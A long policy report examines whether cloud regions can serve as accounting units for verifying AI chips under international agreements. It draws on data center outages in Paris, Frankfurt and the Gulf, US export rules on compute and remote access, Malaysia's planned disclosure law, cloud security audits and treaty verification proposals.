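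A verifier could narrow the possibilities by renting a machine in the region and timing its replies to a landmark next to the building. A reply in 0.2 milliseconds would put the machine within 20 km of the landmark. That would nearly settle the machine's location in a rural county with a single data center, but it would leave many candidates in Northern Virginia, where AWS's region has dozens. Even in the rural county, the test would link only one rented machine to the building, and the provider could have assigned the chips in the next hall to a different region.

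## What outages and attacks showed about zones and buildings

Cloud companies rarely disclose which buildings make up a zone, but a fire or a missile strike can reveal some of this. The services that fail with a building show what it housed, and the company usually has to explain the loss to its customers. This has happened in Paris, Frankfurt and the Gulf. These few cases probably aren't typical, because failures that customers don't notice seldom lead to public reports.

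### The fire in Paris

Google's Paris region, europe-west9, has three zones and three buildings with separate power, cooling and networks, which might suggest that each zone has its own building. On April 25, 2023, a cooling pipe leaked in one of the buildings, in a part Google doesn't use. Google Cloud (2023) reported that water reached a battery room, which caught fire, and a room containing one of zone a's clusters. Google shut down the wet cluster within three hours. Less than four hours after that, the fire service ordered Google to cut power to the whole building.

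Zone a turned out to have two clusters, apparently both in that building. The cluster that got wet ran 58 percent of the zone's virtual machines, the software-defined computers that customers rent. Google restarted the other cluster the next day but retired the wet one because of smoke damage. Zone a came back with less than half of its virtual machines but kept its name, so an inspector who compared lists of Google's zones from before and after the fire would have found no difference. Google didn't say how many physical machines or chips either cluster had, so the 58 percent is only a rough guide to how much computing power the zone lost.

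An inspector would also want to know what Google did with the damaged machines. Before Google retired the cluster, cleaners took the racks apart, removed the soot and reassembled them. Engineers then switched on all the equipment to recover customers' data, so Google wrote off machines that had just been running. The IAEA's template for safeguards agreements allows a state to record an accidental loss only if the nuclear material is irretrievable. An agreement on AI chips would need a similar rule, because an owner could otherwise write off a working chip as fire damage and keep using it elsewhere. Google may well have scrapped the machines, but its report doesn't cover what happened to them.

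The fire also exposed a mistake in how Google had placed copies of Spanner, a database that the systems managing a region depend on. Spanner keeps three copies of its data and needs at least two to work. Google meant to put one copy in each building, but two were in the building that lost power. The database was down for nearly 14 hours, and customers had trouble in all three zones even though two buildings still had electricity. Google blamed a misconfiguration and began checking every other region for the same problem.

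Google had strong reasons to get this right and full access to its own records, yet it seems to have discovered the error only when the building went offline. A provider could therefore honestly tell a verifier what is in each building and still be wrong.

### Did two zones share a building?

Parametrix, a company that monitors cloud outages and insures against them, gave a different account in *Google Cloud Outage Paris Region* (2023), reporting that the fire forced Google to power down all of zone a and part of zone c. If so, one building housed parts of two zones, and zone c extended into at least one other building.

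Google's final report mentions machines from only zone a in the damaged building, but some of Google's other statements fit Parametrix's version. During the outage, Google told customers that the leak had led to "a shutdown of multiple zones". The two misplaced Spanner copies were also in different clusters. If Google had placed one copy in each zone, two zones sharing a building would explain how two copies ended up there.

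Google's figures on disks are harder to interpret. Among disks with copies in two zones, 79 percent had a copy in the building that lost power. If each zone had its own building and customers spread their disks evenly, the figure would be about 67 percent. The higher figure could mean that the building served more than one zone, or that many customers prefer zone a. Google reported that no disk had both copies in that building. If part of zone c was there, Google must have checked buildings as well as zones when it placed the copies.

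The evidence leans towards Parametrix's account but isn't conclusive. Errors in zone c could have come from the failed database rather than a loss of power, and Parametrix didn't explain how it told the two apart. If Parametrix is right, an inspector in Paris would have had the same problem as in Stockholm, where zones share a building and only Google can divide the chips between them. Customers with copies of their software in both zones could also have lost both at once.

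### A smaller failure in Frankfurt

In October 2024, an arc flash, a burst of electricity through the air, damaged a power unit in one of Google's Frankfurt data centers. The building's cooling weakened, and Google shut down some equipment to keep it from overheating. Google Cloud's *Multiple GCP services impacted in the europe-west3-c zone* (2024) describes this as a partial shutdown of zone c that lasted 7 hours and 39 minutes. Google didn't specify whether the rest of the zone was in other buildings or in a part of the damaged building that kept running.

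The separation between zones held up better than in Paris. In the other two zones, fewer than 1 percent of operations on machines and disks failed, and a misconfigured access-control service caused those failures. But Google's notices would have been a poor record for an inspector. In less than an hour that night, they changed from describing a problem in one zone to describing one in the whole region, and back again. A preliminary report also called the zone europe-west5-c in one place, which would put it in a different region.

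### The strikes on AWS in the Gulf

At the start of March 2026, during Iran's war with the United States and Israel, Iranian drones hit two AWS data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a drone damaged a third data center, in Bahrain, when it landed nearby. The Uptime Institute, a data center research group, called this the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud providers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

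Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) reproduces the stages of AWS's public explanation. AWS first reported errors in one Bahrain zone, then a "localized power issue", and confirmed the drone damage about 18 hours after its first notice. The table compares AWS's early account of each zone with its September statements.

| Zone | Early March 2026 | September 15, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| mec1-az1 (UAE) | Operating normally, with some indirect effects | Affected; recovery work continuing |
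| mec1-az2 (UAE) | Significantly impaired | AWS can't restore data held only there |
| mec1-az3 (UAE) | Significantly impaired | Affected; recovery work continuing |
| mes1-az2 (Bahrain) | No power | AWS can't restore data held only in the region |
| mes1-az1 and mes1-az3 (Bahrain) | Unaffected | AWS can't restore data held only in the region |

In the March drone strikes, each damaged facility corresponded to one disrupted zone. That is a little surprising, since a zone can contain several data centers, and Mike Chapple, an IT professor quoted in AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters*, said the others can normally take over when one fails. Perhaps these zones had only one data center each, or their buildings shared a power supply that the strikes cut. AWS disclosed how many facilities the drones had damaged, but not how many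 it had in each zone. If each Gulf zone had only one data center, it was a very different unit of account from AWS's zones in Northern Virginia, which average several.

Some reporters treated zones as buildings. An AFP story published by Geo News, *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026), reported that AWS had three "sites" in Bahrain, according to its website, but AWS lists three zones there.

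It is also unclear when Bahrain lost its second zone. AWS dated the disruption to April, according to Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. But Alkira's *Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region* (2026), a notice from a networking company that uses AWS, describes trouble in a second Bahrain zone in the early afternoon of March 23. Kong's *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026), from another AWS customer, records rising errors that evening and the loss of several zones by April 2. AWS may have dated the disruption from when the zone failed completely. Alkira called the two zones AZ0 and AZ1, and outsiders can't match those names to AWS's zone IDs.

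These notices are the best independent evidence on timing, because Alkira and Kong observed the failures in their own systems. MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) is less independent, since on March 25 it still reported to database customers that one Bahrain zone was impaired "according to AWS".

### Names that outlasted the machines

In early September 2026, six months after the first strikes, AWS's public zone list still included all three UAE zones and all three Bahrain zones, with no note about the damage. Ten days later, AWS announced that it couldn't restore resources held only in Bahrain or only in mec1-az2, which together make up four of the six zones.

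If each of the six zones had held 5,000 AI chips before the war, a verifier relying on the list would still count 30,000, but customers couldn't have used the 20,000 in those four zones. Some of the 20,000 might be destroyed, some damaged and some intact in a building without power. Each group would need a different entry, and inspectors might be unable to enter the buildings to count the chips.

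The zone names will probably stay in use after this hardware is gone. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) quotes AWS as saying that it is "replacing the affected infrastructure" in the UAE. AWS could install new machines in a new building and call it mec1-az2 again. It promises that a zone ID refers to the same location across accounts at any one time, but the ID needn't refer to the same location for one account over several years.

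Google removed its Paris region, europe-west9, from the list of available regions for about 15 hours because its failed management systems were disrupting customers around the world. A verifier who checked the list that morning would have found no Paris region, although Google had shut down only one of the region's three buildings.

Other public records of the Gulf outage are misleading too. Pingoru marks the Bahrain incident as resolved on April 21, when the region had been offline for weeks. MongoDB marked its notice as resolved on September 3 to tidy up its status page, and explained in the same post that the problem was still going on.

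### Finding the damaged buildings

Outsiders had trouble connecting the damage to particular buildings. AWS's list gives the location of mec1-az2 only as the United Arab Emirates. The Stack's *Get your data out now, says AWS on ME-CENTRAL-1* placed it in Dubai, but AWS's published descriptions of the strikes don't give a city.

Satellite images gave limited information about the damage. *Ground Truth*, an assessment by the satellite-analysis firm SynMax, found a visible change to the roof of an AWS data center in the UAE in images with 3-meter resolution. SynMax thought that any damage too small to see was probably manageable. However, AWS reported structural damage, power loss and water damage from firefighting, and later gave up on recovering the data in mec1-az2. The roof in SynMax's images may have belonged to a different zone, but in any case images of a roof can't show water damage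 to the servers inside.

Iran struck AWS sites in Bahrain again in July and released detailed images of two damaged data centers, in the towns of Zallaq and Askar. Bloomberg checked the claim against coarser images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, and according to OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show*, an analyst there found damage at both sites but couldn't tell how much. Sharper images might have helped, but Clubic's *D'après les images satellite, l’Iran a bien détruit les data centers d’Amazon* reports that the US government had asked the imaging companies Planet Labs and Vantor to limit what they released from the region, and both had complied.

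The strikes on Askar revealed that the telecoms company Batelco operates the data center and hosts AWS equipment there, as ICT Business also reports. Batelco could in principle tell a verifier which rooms AWS uses and when equipment arrived or left. When Bloomberg asked about the strikes, Batelco didn't respond and Amazon declined to comment.

None of these reports links Zallaq or Askar to one of the three Bahrain zone IDs. In March, outsiders could have matched a site to a zone by comparing the time of a strike with the time a zone failed. They couldn't do this with the July strikes because the region had already been offline for more than three months.

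No one outside AWS learned how many servers or AI chips the strikes had put out of use. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, included the strikes in its review of that quarter's disruptions. IT Brief New Zealand reports that Cloudflare found connection failures in the two regions rose over several days. This is useful outside evidence that the regions were in trouble, but it doesn't show how many chips were affected, because a region with 2,000 chips could have the same failure rate as one with 20,000.

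### Where the work went

The strikes also set off a mass migration of workloads. On March 2, AWS at first suggested that customers in Bahrain use its other zones there. That evening, US time, it advised customers throughout the Middle East to consider moving to regions in the United States, Europe or Asia Pacific. Red Hat's *AWS Outage* (2026) first advised the software company's customers to use another UAE zone, then four hours later advised them to recover their systems in another region, ideally in Europe.

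Customers had to choose a new region and rebuild their systems there, often from backups, because no scheduler did it for them. EnterpriseAM, a news company that uses AWS, moved its website to another country and restored missing data by hand from its own computers. It reported that the ride-hailing company Careem and the delivery company Talabat were also running again, as customers moved to AWS facilities in Europe, the United States and Asia.

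Customers had limited time to move out of the region and didn't know how much. By April 1, MongoDB could no longer move databases out of Bahrain or restore them from backups kept only there. Meta's and Microsoft's schedulers save a job's state before moving it, but a customer whose building has lost power needs to have already saved a copy elsewhere.

Like any workload move, the evacuation would change the chip-hours used in each country, not the number of chips there. If a company in Dubai had replaced 500 rented AI chips in the UAE with 500 in Frankfurt, Germany would have the same number of chips as before, and the UAE would have fewer only if the strikes had destroyed some.

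Customers know where they moved, so these moves are easier to trace than ones a scheduler makes without telling them. But a verifier would have to ask each customer. AWS said in September that most customers in both regions had moved, without giving a breakdown by destination. The companies that publicly described their moves are probably not a representative sample. They ran websites, payment services and apps, so their descriptions are weak evidence about where any large AI jobs went.

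Customers would normally also have usage records showing when they stopped renting machines in a region. But when AWS waived all charges in its UAE region for March, it removed that month's usage records too. In an email quoted by longform.social, AWS told customers that they would "not see any March 2026 usage" for the region in their cost reports. Last Week in AWS, a newsletter about the company, considered the waiver reasonable but objected to the removal of the records. AWS may have removed them simply because there was nothing left to bill. But many customers left the UAE that month, and those who hadn't saved copies lost a record of when they did so.

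## How laws and audits have drawn the boundary

Governments have had to choose units for counting AI compute in their laws. Since 2023 the United States has tried the cluster, the country, the company and, most recently, the computing power available to a particular group of customers, but not the cloud region. Regions appear in the audit reports that cloud companies buy to reassure their customers, but those auditors don't count chips.

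### A cluster in a single data center

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster. The reports had to include the cluster's location and total computing power. The order defined such a cluster as machines "physically co-located in a single datacenter", joined by networking of more than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI.

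An Nvidia H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so a cluster needed roughly 101,000 of them to reach the threshold. The order didn't specify which kind of operation to count, and the chip performs 8-bit operations twice as fast, so counting those would halve the number of chips needed.

An owner could have stayed below the threshold by splitting chips between two buildings. Two neighboring buildings with 60,000 H100s each would both have been below it in 16-bit operations, even if all 120,000 chips trained one model. Meta has since run jobs on 100,000 GPUs across several buildings.

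In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule to implement the order, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* quotes the proposed definition, which no longer mentions a single data center. It covers any set of machines connected by data center networking of more than 300 gigabits per second, three times the speed in the order, as a comparison by the law firm Mayer Brown (2024) confirms. Two neighboring buildings could have counted as one cluster if fast enough cables joined them. The four US regions in Google's experiment, linked at 2 to 5 gigabits per second, would still have counted as separate sites.

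Owners would have had to report every quarter, and failing to report could have led to a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and BIS never finalized the proposal.

### Caps by country and by company

A week before Biden left office, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which used countries and companies as its units. It measured chips by total processing performance (TPP), a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, whether one counts its 16-bit operations or its faster 8-bit ones.

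Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes three groups of countries. The United States and 18 allies had no cap on chips. BIS would normally refuse licenses for Macau and 23 countries under arms embargoes, including China. Every other country had a default allocation of 790 million TPP, or about 49,900 H100s, which it could double by making security commitments to the US government.

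Large cloud companies could get a single authorization to build around the world, but only if they met limits on where they put their chips. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), they had to keep at least 75 percent of their controlled chips in the United States and allied or partner countries. They could put no more than 7 percent in any one country outside that group. A company with a million H100s could therefore have placed up to 70,000 in Brazil.

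Both units would have made relabelling within a country harmless. If a provider had moved a building from one Brazilian region to another on paper, neither Brazil's total nor the company's would have changed. The percentages would have been harder to check, because the 7 percent limit depends on how many chips the company has worldwide. An inspector who counted exactly 70,000 chips in Brazil would still have needed the company's figures for every other country.

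BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

### Counting what customers can use

By then, a chip's location had become a poor guide to who was using it. Carnegie Endowment (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, was using about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center. US law stopped Chinese companies from buying such chips, but according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the companies appeared free to rent time on the chips in other countries.

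The rule that replaced the Diffusion Rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19, 2026. It added section 744.24 to the US export regulations, under which anyone who exports advanced AI chips, or passes them on abroad, needs a license if they know the chips are going to a data center that gives certain companies remote access to more than 12 million TPP. The requirement covers companies headquartered in Macau or in one of 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. It also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places, so a Chinese firm can't avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

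BIS didn't translate the threshold into chips, but the sum is short:

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000\ \text{TPP}}{15{,}832\ \text{TPP per H100}} \approx 757.96$$

The 758th H100 therefore takes a data center over the limit. National Law Review gives equivalents for newer chips, including 334 of Nvidia's B200s or 223 of its B300s. At the B200's rating, INF Tech's 2,300 chips would total about 83 million TPP, nearly seven times the threshold.

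The table converts each US limit into H100s.

| Rule | Unit | Limit | In H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, October 2023 | Cluster in a single data center | 10²⁰ operations per second | About 101,000 |
| Diffusion Rule, country allocation | Country | 790 million TPP | About 49,900 |
| Diffusion Rule, exemption for small orders | Recipient, per calendar year | 26.9 million TPP | About 1,700 |
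| Section 744.24 | Access by covered companies at one data center or several linked ones | 12 million TPP | 758 |

A facility with 758 H100s would need less than 1 megawatt, too little for analysts to identify it reliably in satellite images. Export officials previously focused on much larger sites. BIS guidance from May 2025 told exporters to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts, enough power for about 10,000 H100s.

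Section 744.24 limits capacity, not chip-hours. On its plain wording, a Chinese company could use 700 H100s around the clock for a year, or 6.1 million chip-hours, without triggering it. A Chinese company with access to 800 H100s for a week would trigger it, even though it could use at most 134,400 chip-hours.

The rule also does not cover data centers in the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported. Section 744.24 would not cover a Chinese company renting 5,000 H100s in Ohio.

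### Linked data centers

A provider can't always stay below the threshold by spreading a customer's work over several sites, because BIS adds up access across "linked data centers". According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), these are facilities whose physical or digital networks let them operate together by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes them as a single pooled resource.

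This definition depends on what the machines do together, so a provider can't change the unit by renaming a region. Meta's data centers would fit the definition well if Meta rented them out, since one queue assigns jobs to tens of regions and a separate program copies data between them. Zones in a public cloud region would probably fit too.

Separate public regions are harder to classify. Customers usually choose one, and providers design regions to work independently, but AWS's global cross-Region inference balances requests across every commercial region that supports a model. If BIS considers that enough to link data centers, a provider's regions in Tokyo, Frankfurt and São Paulo could form one unit under section 744.24.

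Lawyers also summarize the test differently. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer lists sharing, balancing and replicating together, whereas another National Law Review (2026) article refers to data centers that share computing resources "or" workloads. The difference could matter for a training run split between two sites that each use their own data, because the sites share a job but may not replicate data or balance workloads.

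A provider can also remove the links between its sites. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises companies with several sites to consider separating the compute that serves Chinese and other covered customers from the rest. Suppose a provider had ten unconnected sites and rented 700 H100s to covered companies at each. Every site would be under the limit, but together they would supply 7,000 chips, or 111 million TPP. If a customer then trained one model across all ten, BIS could argue that the training had linked them, but only if it learned of the run.

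### When installed chips change use

Chips can also come under the rule years after they arrive. BIS treats a change from a permitted to a prohibited use as a "transfer (in-country)", a term in export law for a change in an item's user or use within one foreign country. This applies even if the chips stay in the same rack with the same owner.

Suppose a data center in Osaka has 5,000 H100s and rents 500 of them to a Chinese company. Those 500 chips total 7.9 million TPP, so the operator needs no license under section 744.24. If the customer rents another 300 in March, its access rises to 12.7 million TPP, and the operator needs a license even if it had nothing to do with importing the chips. If the operator moved all 5,000 chips to another of its buildings in Japan and kept the same customers, that would not count as a transfer. An inspector who counted the chips in the original building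 would detect the move but not the new rental.

How the customer uses the chips can also matter. The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products in an online shop, if the exporter reports the arrangement. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the exemption excludes systems that generate new content. A Chinese video company could therefore rent 5,000 H100s to rank videos, but it would lose the exemption if it used them overnight to train a chatbot. The building would look the same, and the operator might not know that the use had changed.

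### The records that show remote use

BIS relies mainly on records about customers. Before selling chips to a foreign data center, a supplier should obtain information on how the data center checks its customers, including whether anyone in Macau or an embargoed country owns or controls those customers. If the data center refuses to answer or can't, BIS presumes that the supplier knows about a prohibited use, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains. The supplier then has to resolve the doubt or get a license.

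Suppliers who ship without a license must also warn the buyer that a later change of use may need one, according to Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026). After that warning, the buyer can't easily claim ignorance.

The checks have to cover more than the customer named in the contract, because the rule also applies when a data center rents chips to, for example, a Singaporean company that trains a model for a Chinese one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects data centers to amend their contracts so that customers disclose whom they work for. Even with these disclosures, the records would show who was entitled to use the chips and who owned the customer, but not what ran on the chips.

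Another part of the rule is closer to the IAEA's record of receipts. Chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a license, unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. Suppliers who use that exclusion must report to BIS every month. According to the second National Law Review article, each report lists the parties and their parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date.

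BIS would learn from these reports, for instance, when Microsoft received 5,000 chips in Malaysia. The reports don't have to include a cloud region. They record arrivals, so a verifier would still need a separate record of chips that left or broke.

Records on customers are weakest where the US government has the least access. Some licenses in early 2026 allowed chip exports to China itself, on condition that sellers identified downstream users and prevented unauthorized remote access. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes verifying the intended use of chips inside China as structurally very difficult.

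### What lawyers dispute

The biggest legal question is whether BIS may regulate remote use at all. In January 2009, BIS issued an advisory opinion that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity, and it reaffirmed that opinion in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS later supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it explicit power over cloud access. WilmerHale takes that support as a sign that BIS thought it needed new legislation. The House passed the bill, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, but it hasn't become law.

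BIS can answer that it is regulating hardware, which it has always had the power to do, and that who rents the hardware is part of the hardware's end use. That argument is stronger for a new sale than for a data center whose chips arrived lawfully years ago, but the rule covers both.

Lawyers also dispute what the law was before November. Since 2023, section 744.23 has required a license to export advanced chips "for an entity" from China or another covered country. BIS now maintains that this always included exports to a data center where such a company remotely used more than 50 percent of total compute. It advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments contestable, and National Law Review points out that companies had understood renting to be lawful.

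Whether a customer exceeds the 50 percent limit in section 744.23 can depend on how the "data center" is defined. Suppose a Chinese company uses 4,000 of the 6,000 chips in one building. It has 67 percent of the compute and is the main user. If the data center is instead a campus with 20,000 chips, its share falls to 20 percent. A wider boundary can therefore take a customer below the limit in section 744.23, but it can also bring more remote use under section 744.24, since access adds up. An operator would prefer a large unit for the first test and a small one for the second.

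Nvidia had earlier told its cloud partners to limit Chinese customers to 49 percent of new business, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). BIS's test measures a share of a data center's compute, so a partner that kept to Nvidia's limit on new business could still fail it.

Operators face a more immediate uncertainty about how to count chips rented to different customers. In the Osaka example, the operator might rent 500 H100s to one Chinese company and 300 to an unrelated one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds it unclear whether the operator must combine the two rentals, which determines whether it needs a license.

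Data centers that already provided a "significant volume" of compute to covered companies must obtain licenses by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions". The rule doesn't define that volume for this purpose, though WilmerHale thinks BIS probably means the 12 million TPP threshold. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) says that nobody knows what happens to a data center that applies in time and gets no answer.

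By threatening to withhold future chips, BIS can pressure foreign data centers that it can't inspect freely. An international verifier would have no comparable penalty unless chip-making states agreed to provide one.

### What Malaysia plans to collect

Malaysia, one of the five countries with the new license requirement, is considering a law to collect its own figures on data centers, Reuters reported on November 12 in *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations* (2026). Trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani said data centers would have to disclose their electricity use and how many GPUs they import, and that the government needed to know which companies were behind each site. By then, 55 of the country's 117 approved data center projects were operating, according to The Vanguard USA.

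The Digital Ministry expects to put the plan before Parliament as a bill in 2027. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports that operators would declare only GPUs under US export controls. An agreement between states would presumably require operators to declare other GPUs as well.

Malaysia would be counting GPUs by building, which is easier to check than a region, but import figures alone would not show how many GPUs remained in each building. Johari said some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centers, imported GPUs and then sent them abroad again. If a site imported 3,000 GPUs and sent away 1,000, an import register would still list 3,000.

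Electricity figures would catch the largest errors, such as a site that declared 20,000 H100s but used only 5 megawatts. Like overhead images of cooling equipment, they can't give an exact count, because ordinary servers use power too. The Vanguard USA cites Tom's Hardware's argument that it is "virtually impossible" to work out the number of accelerators from power use alone.

Malaysia's trade ministry told the newspaper The Star that it didn't yet have details of operators' clients in China. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, found this understandable because operators had never had to disclose such details and most had signed confidentiality agreements. Many also rent out only space and power, so they may not know who ultimately uses the chips.

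### Audits of a provider's own boundary

Cloud companies already let outsiders check their data centers because many customers won't buy without an independent security report. The table summarizes the three most common checks.

| Check | Who inspects | What they examine | How often | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP | An accredited assessor | Security of the services and equipment inside an agreed boundary | Yearly, with monthly reports from the provider | Provider |
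| SOC 2, Type 2 | An accounting firm | Whether the provider's security controls worked over a period | Each report usually covers 6 to 12 months | Provider |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | An accredited certification body | How the provider manages security, with visits to a sample of sites | Yearly, with a full renewal every three years | Provider |

FedRAMP is the US government's program for approving the cloud services that its agencies use. Its central idea is the authorization boundary, the set of components that the government approves. The provider draws and documents this boundary, an assessor tests it, and government officials must accept it. AWS has one authorization for its ordinary US regions and another for its GovCloud regions, which serve government customers.

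A FedRAMP boundary resembles a material balance area more closely than a region does, because the provider must keep an inventory of the components inside, with an identifier for each, and notify the government of significant changes. An assessor has good reason to look for servers missing from the inventory, since they may also have missed security updates. But the program allows scanning a sample of identical machines, so an assessor can approve a system without counting every server. FedRAMP has been replacing some of its paperwork with automated checks since 2025, and the details of the inventory may change.

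For a SOC 2 report, the provider describes its system and its controls, and an accounting firm tests whether the description is fair and the controls worked. The large cloud companies' reports list the regions in scope. An auditor might select 40 visits to a data center from the entry log and check that someone approved each one. This is evidence that the log is reliable, and a verifier could use it to find out when equipment arrived. However, the auditor would have no reason to object if the number of chips in a region had doubled since last year.

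ISO/IEC 27001 certificates can list a provider's data centers, as Google's does. A verifier could compare successive certificates to spot new data centers, although the list may not show which region each one belongs to.

When an organization has many similar sites, certification bodies visit only a sample of them. Their common rule starts from the square root of the number of sites for the first audit, and 0.6 times that for each of the two yearly follow-ups. With 100 data centers, they would visit 10, then 6, then 6 more, so at least 78 would go unvisited before the certificate came up for renewal. That may be enough to judge whether a company follows its own procedures, but a provider could easily have an undeclared hall in one of the other 78.

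In all three cases the provider chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor still has a reputation and an accreditation to protect, and a customer harmed by a careless report may sue. Under the IAEA's template, the agency pays for its own inspections, and a state can't replace it with a more lenient inspector. An AI agreement could use the same audit firms, which know the buildings, but whoever enforces it would need to hire them directly and have them count compute.

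### Promises to keep data in Europe

European customers often want a promise about the location of their data, because EU law restricts sending personal data abroad and some governments worry about US officials' access to it. Microsoft's EU Data Boundary commits the company to storing and processing customer data within the EU and the four countries of the European Free Trade Association, with exceptions such as some work on security threats. The boundary covers 31 countries, so Microsoft could move a job from Ireland to Poland without breaking its commitment.

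AWS went further with its European Sovereign Cloud, which opened in Brandenburg, Germany, in January 2026. AWS runs it separately from its other regions, with its own accounts and billing and with staff in the EU. That separation would help a verifier, because usage records for those machines stay within one system.

Customers mostly check such commitments through contracts and the audit reports above. Germany's C5 standard, a security catalogue from the federal cybersecurity office, adds a requirement that providers disclose where they process and store data. The provider again pays an accounting firm to examine its claims, usually for a period of up to a year.

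These promises cover a customer's data but don't restrict who else may use the chips. A data center in Germany could train a model for a company in Texas all month without breaking any promise to its European customers, as long as their data stayed where it was.

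## Which transfers an outside verifier could observe at a region's boundary

Neither American export rules nor cloud audits count chips by region. A treaty still could, and there are practical reasons to do so.

### Arguments for and against the region

A declaration by region would be short, since a large provider has far fewer regions than data centers. Customers' contracts, invoices and activity logs already use region names, so a verifier could compare them with the provider's declaration. Nearly every region is also under a single government, which would declare it. Declaring by region would also leave out street addresses, which governments have had more reason to want since the drone strikes on AWS in the Gulf.

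The main argument against using the region as an accounting unit is that the provider under inspection draws its boundary. A balance compares the stock of chips in one place on two dates. If the provider adds a building to the region between those dates, the two counts cover different places, and the difference between them no longer shows whether chips went missing. An honest change upsets the balance as much as a dishonest one, and Google is adding data centers in Stockholm and Osaka for ordinary business reasons.

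A treaty could require joint consent to any change, as nuclear safeguards agreements do, but companies would then need an international body's permission to reorganize a commercial product.

A region's size also makes chips hard to track. If 300 chips are missing from a region with dozens of buildings, inspectors don't know which building to search, and the region's total doesn't change when chips move between its buildings.

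### The units that verification proposals use

None of the main proposals for verifying AI agreements uses the cloud region as its unit. Baker and colleagues use the cluster, but define it much more broadly than usual. Their large-scale cluster is any set of chips under one entity's control with the computing power of thousands of high-end AI chips, even if they are in many locations. A cloud company's chips in all its regions could therefore count as one cluster. Owners would declare what they have and users would declare what they do with it, so a cloud provider and its customer could both have to report.

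Scher and Thiergart propose tracking individual chips. Inspectors would visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to confirm that none leave.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) mostly uses the data center as its unit but also considers smaller ones. One is the pod, a group of dozens to hundreds of chips that work together. Another is a data center in a shipping container, which inspectors would examine before its owner moved it to a secret place. Devices inside would keep sending signed evidence that nobody had tampered with the hardware. The verifier would know which container the chips were in (their logical location) but not where the container was.

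Harack and colleagues call the container idea speculative, but it suggests that an accounting unit does not need an address if its boundary is sealed. A cloud region has an approximate location but no sealed boundary.

Koopmanschap and Barten want all chips above an agreement's threshold to be in monitored facilities, partly because the operator can cut power to a whole facility from one point, which isn't possible for a region with several buildings. They also compared eight proposals for AI agreements, which cover the movement of chips more often than remote customers. Seven include a register of chip locations and seven include on-site inspectors, but only three include re-running declared work and only one restricts cloud access for countries outside the agreement.

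*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the most detailed definition of a chip cluster. It defines a "covered chip cluster" as a set of AI chips with more computing power or memory than 16 Nvidia H100s. Chips belong to one networked cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between their servers total more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they run jobs together over a network.

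Three servers with eight H100s each are enough to be one cluster if they are in the same building. Two cloud regions with fast fiber between them would also be one cluster. The four US regions in Google's training experiment had slower links, but they would still count as one because they trained one model together. This definition doesn't depend on region names, and neither does the American rule on linked data centers.

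Governments would have to keep every covered cluster in a declared facility. Every 90 days, they would update a register of the chips' location, type, number, serial numbers and connections to each other. They would also give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, even within one country, so that inspectors could watch. Changing only a cluster's cloud region label wouldn't require notice because no chips move, and the register wouldn't have to list cloud regions.

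### A table of buildings with a change log

A region-based account would therefore need a record of which buildings belong to which region. The provider could give the verifier a table listing each building's permanent ID number, address, region, zone and number of AI chips. When an entry changed, the provider would add a dated line with the old and new values and leave the earlier line in place.

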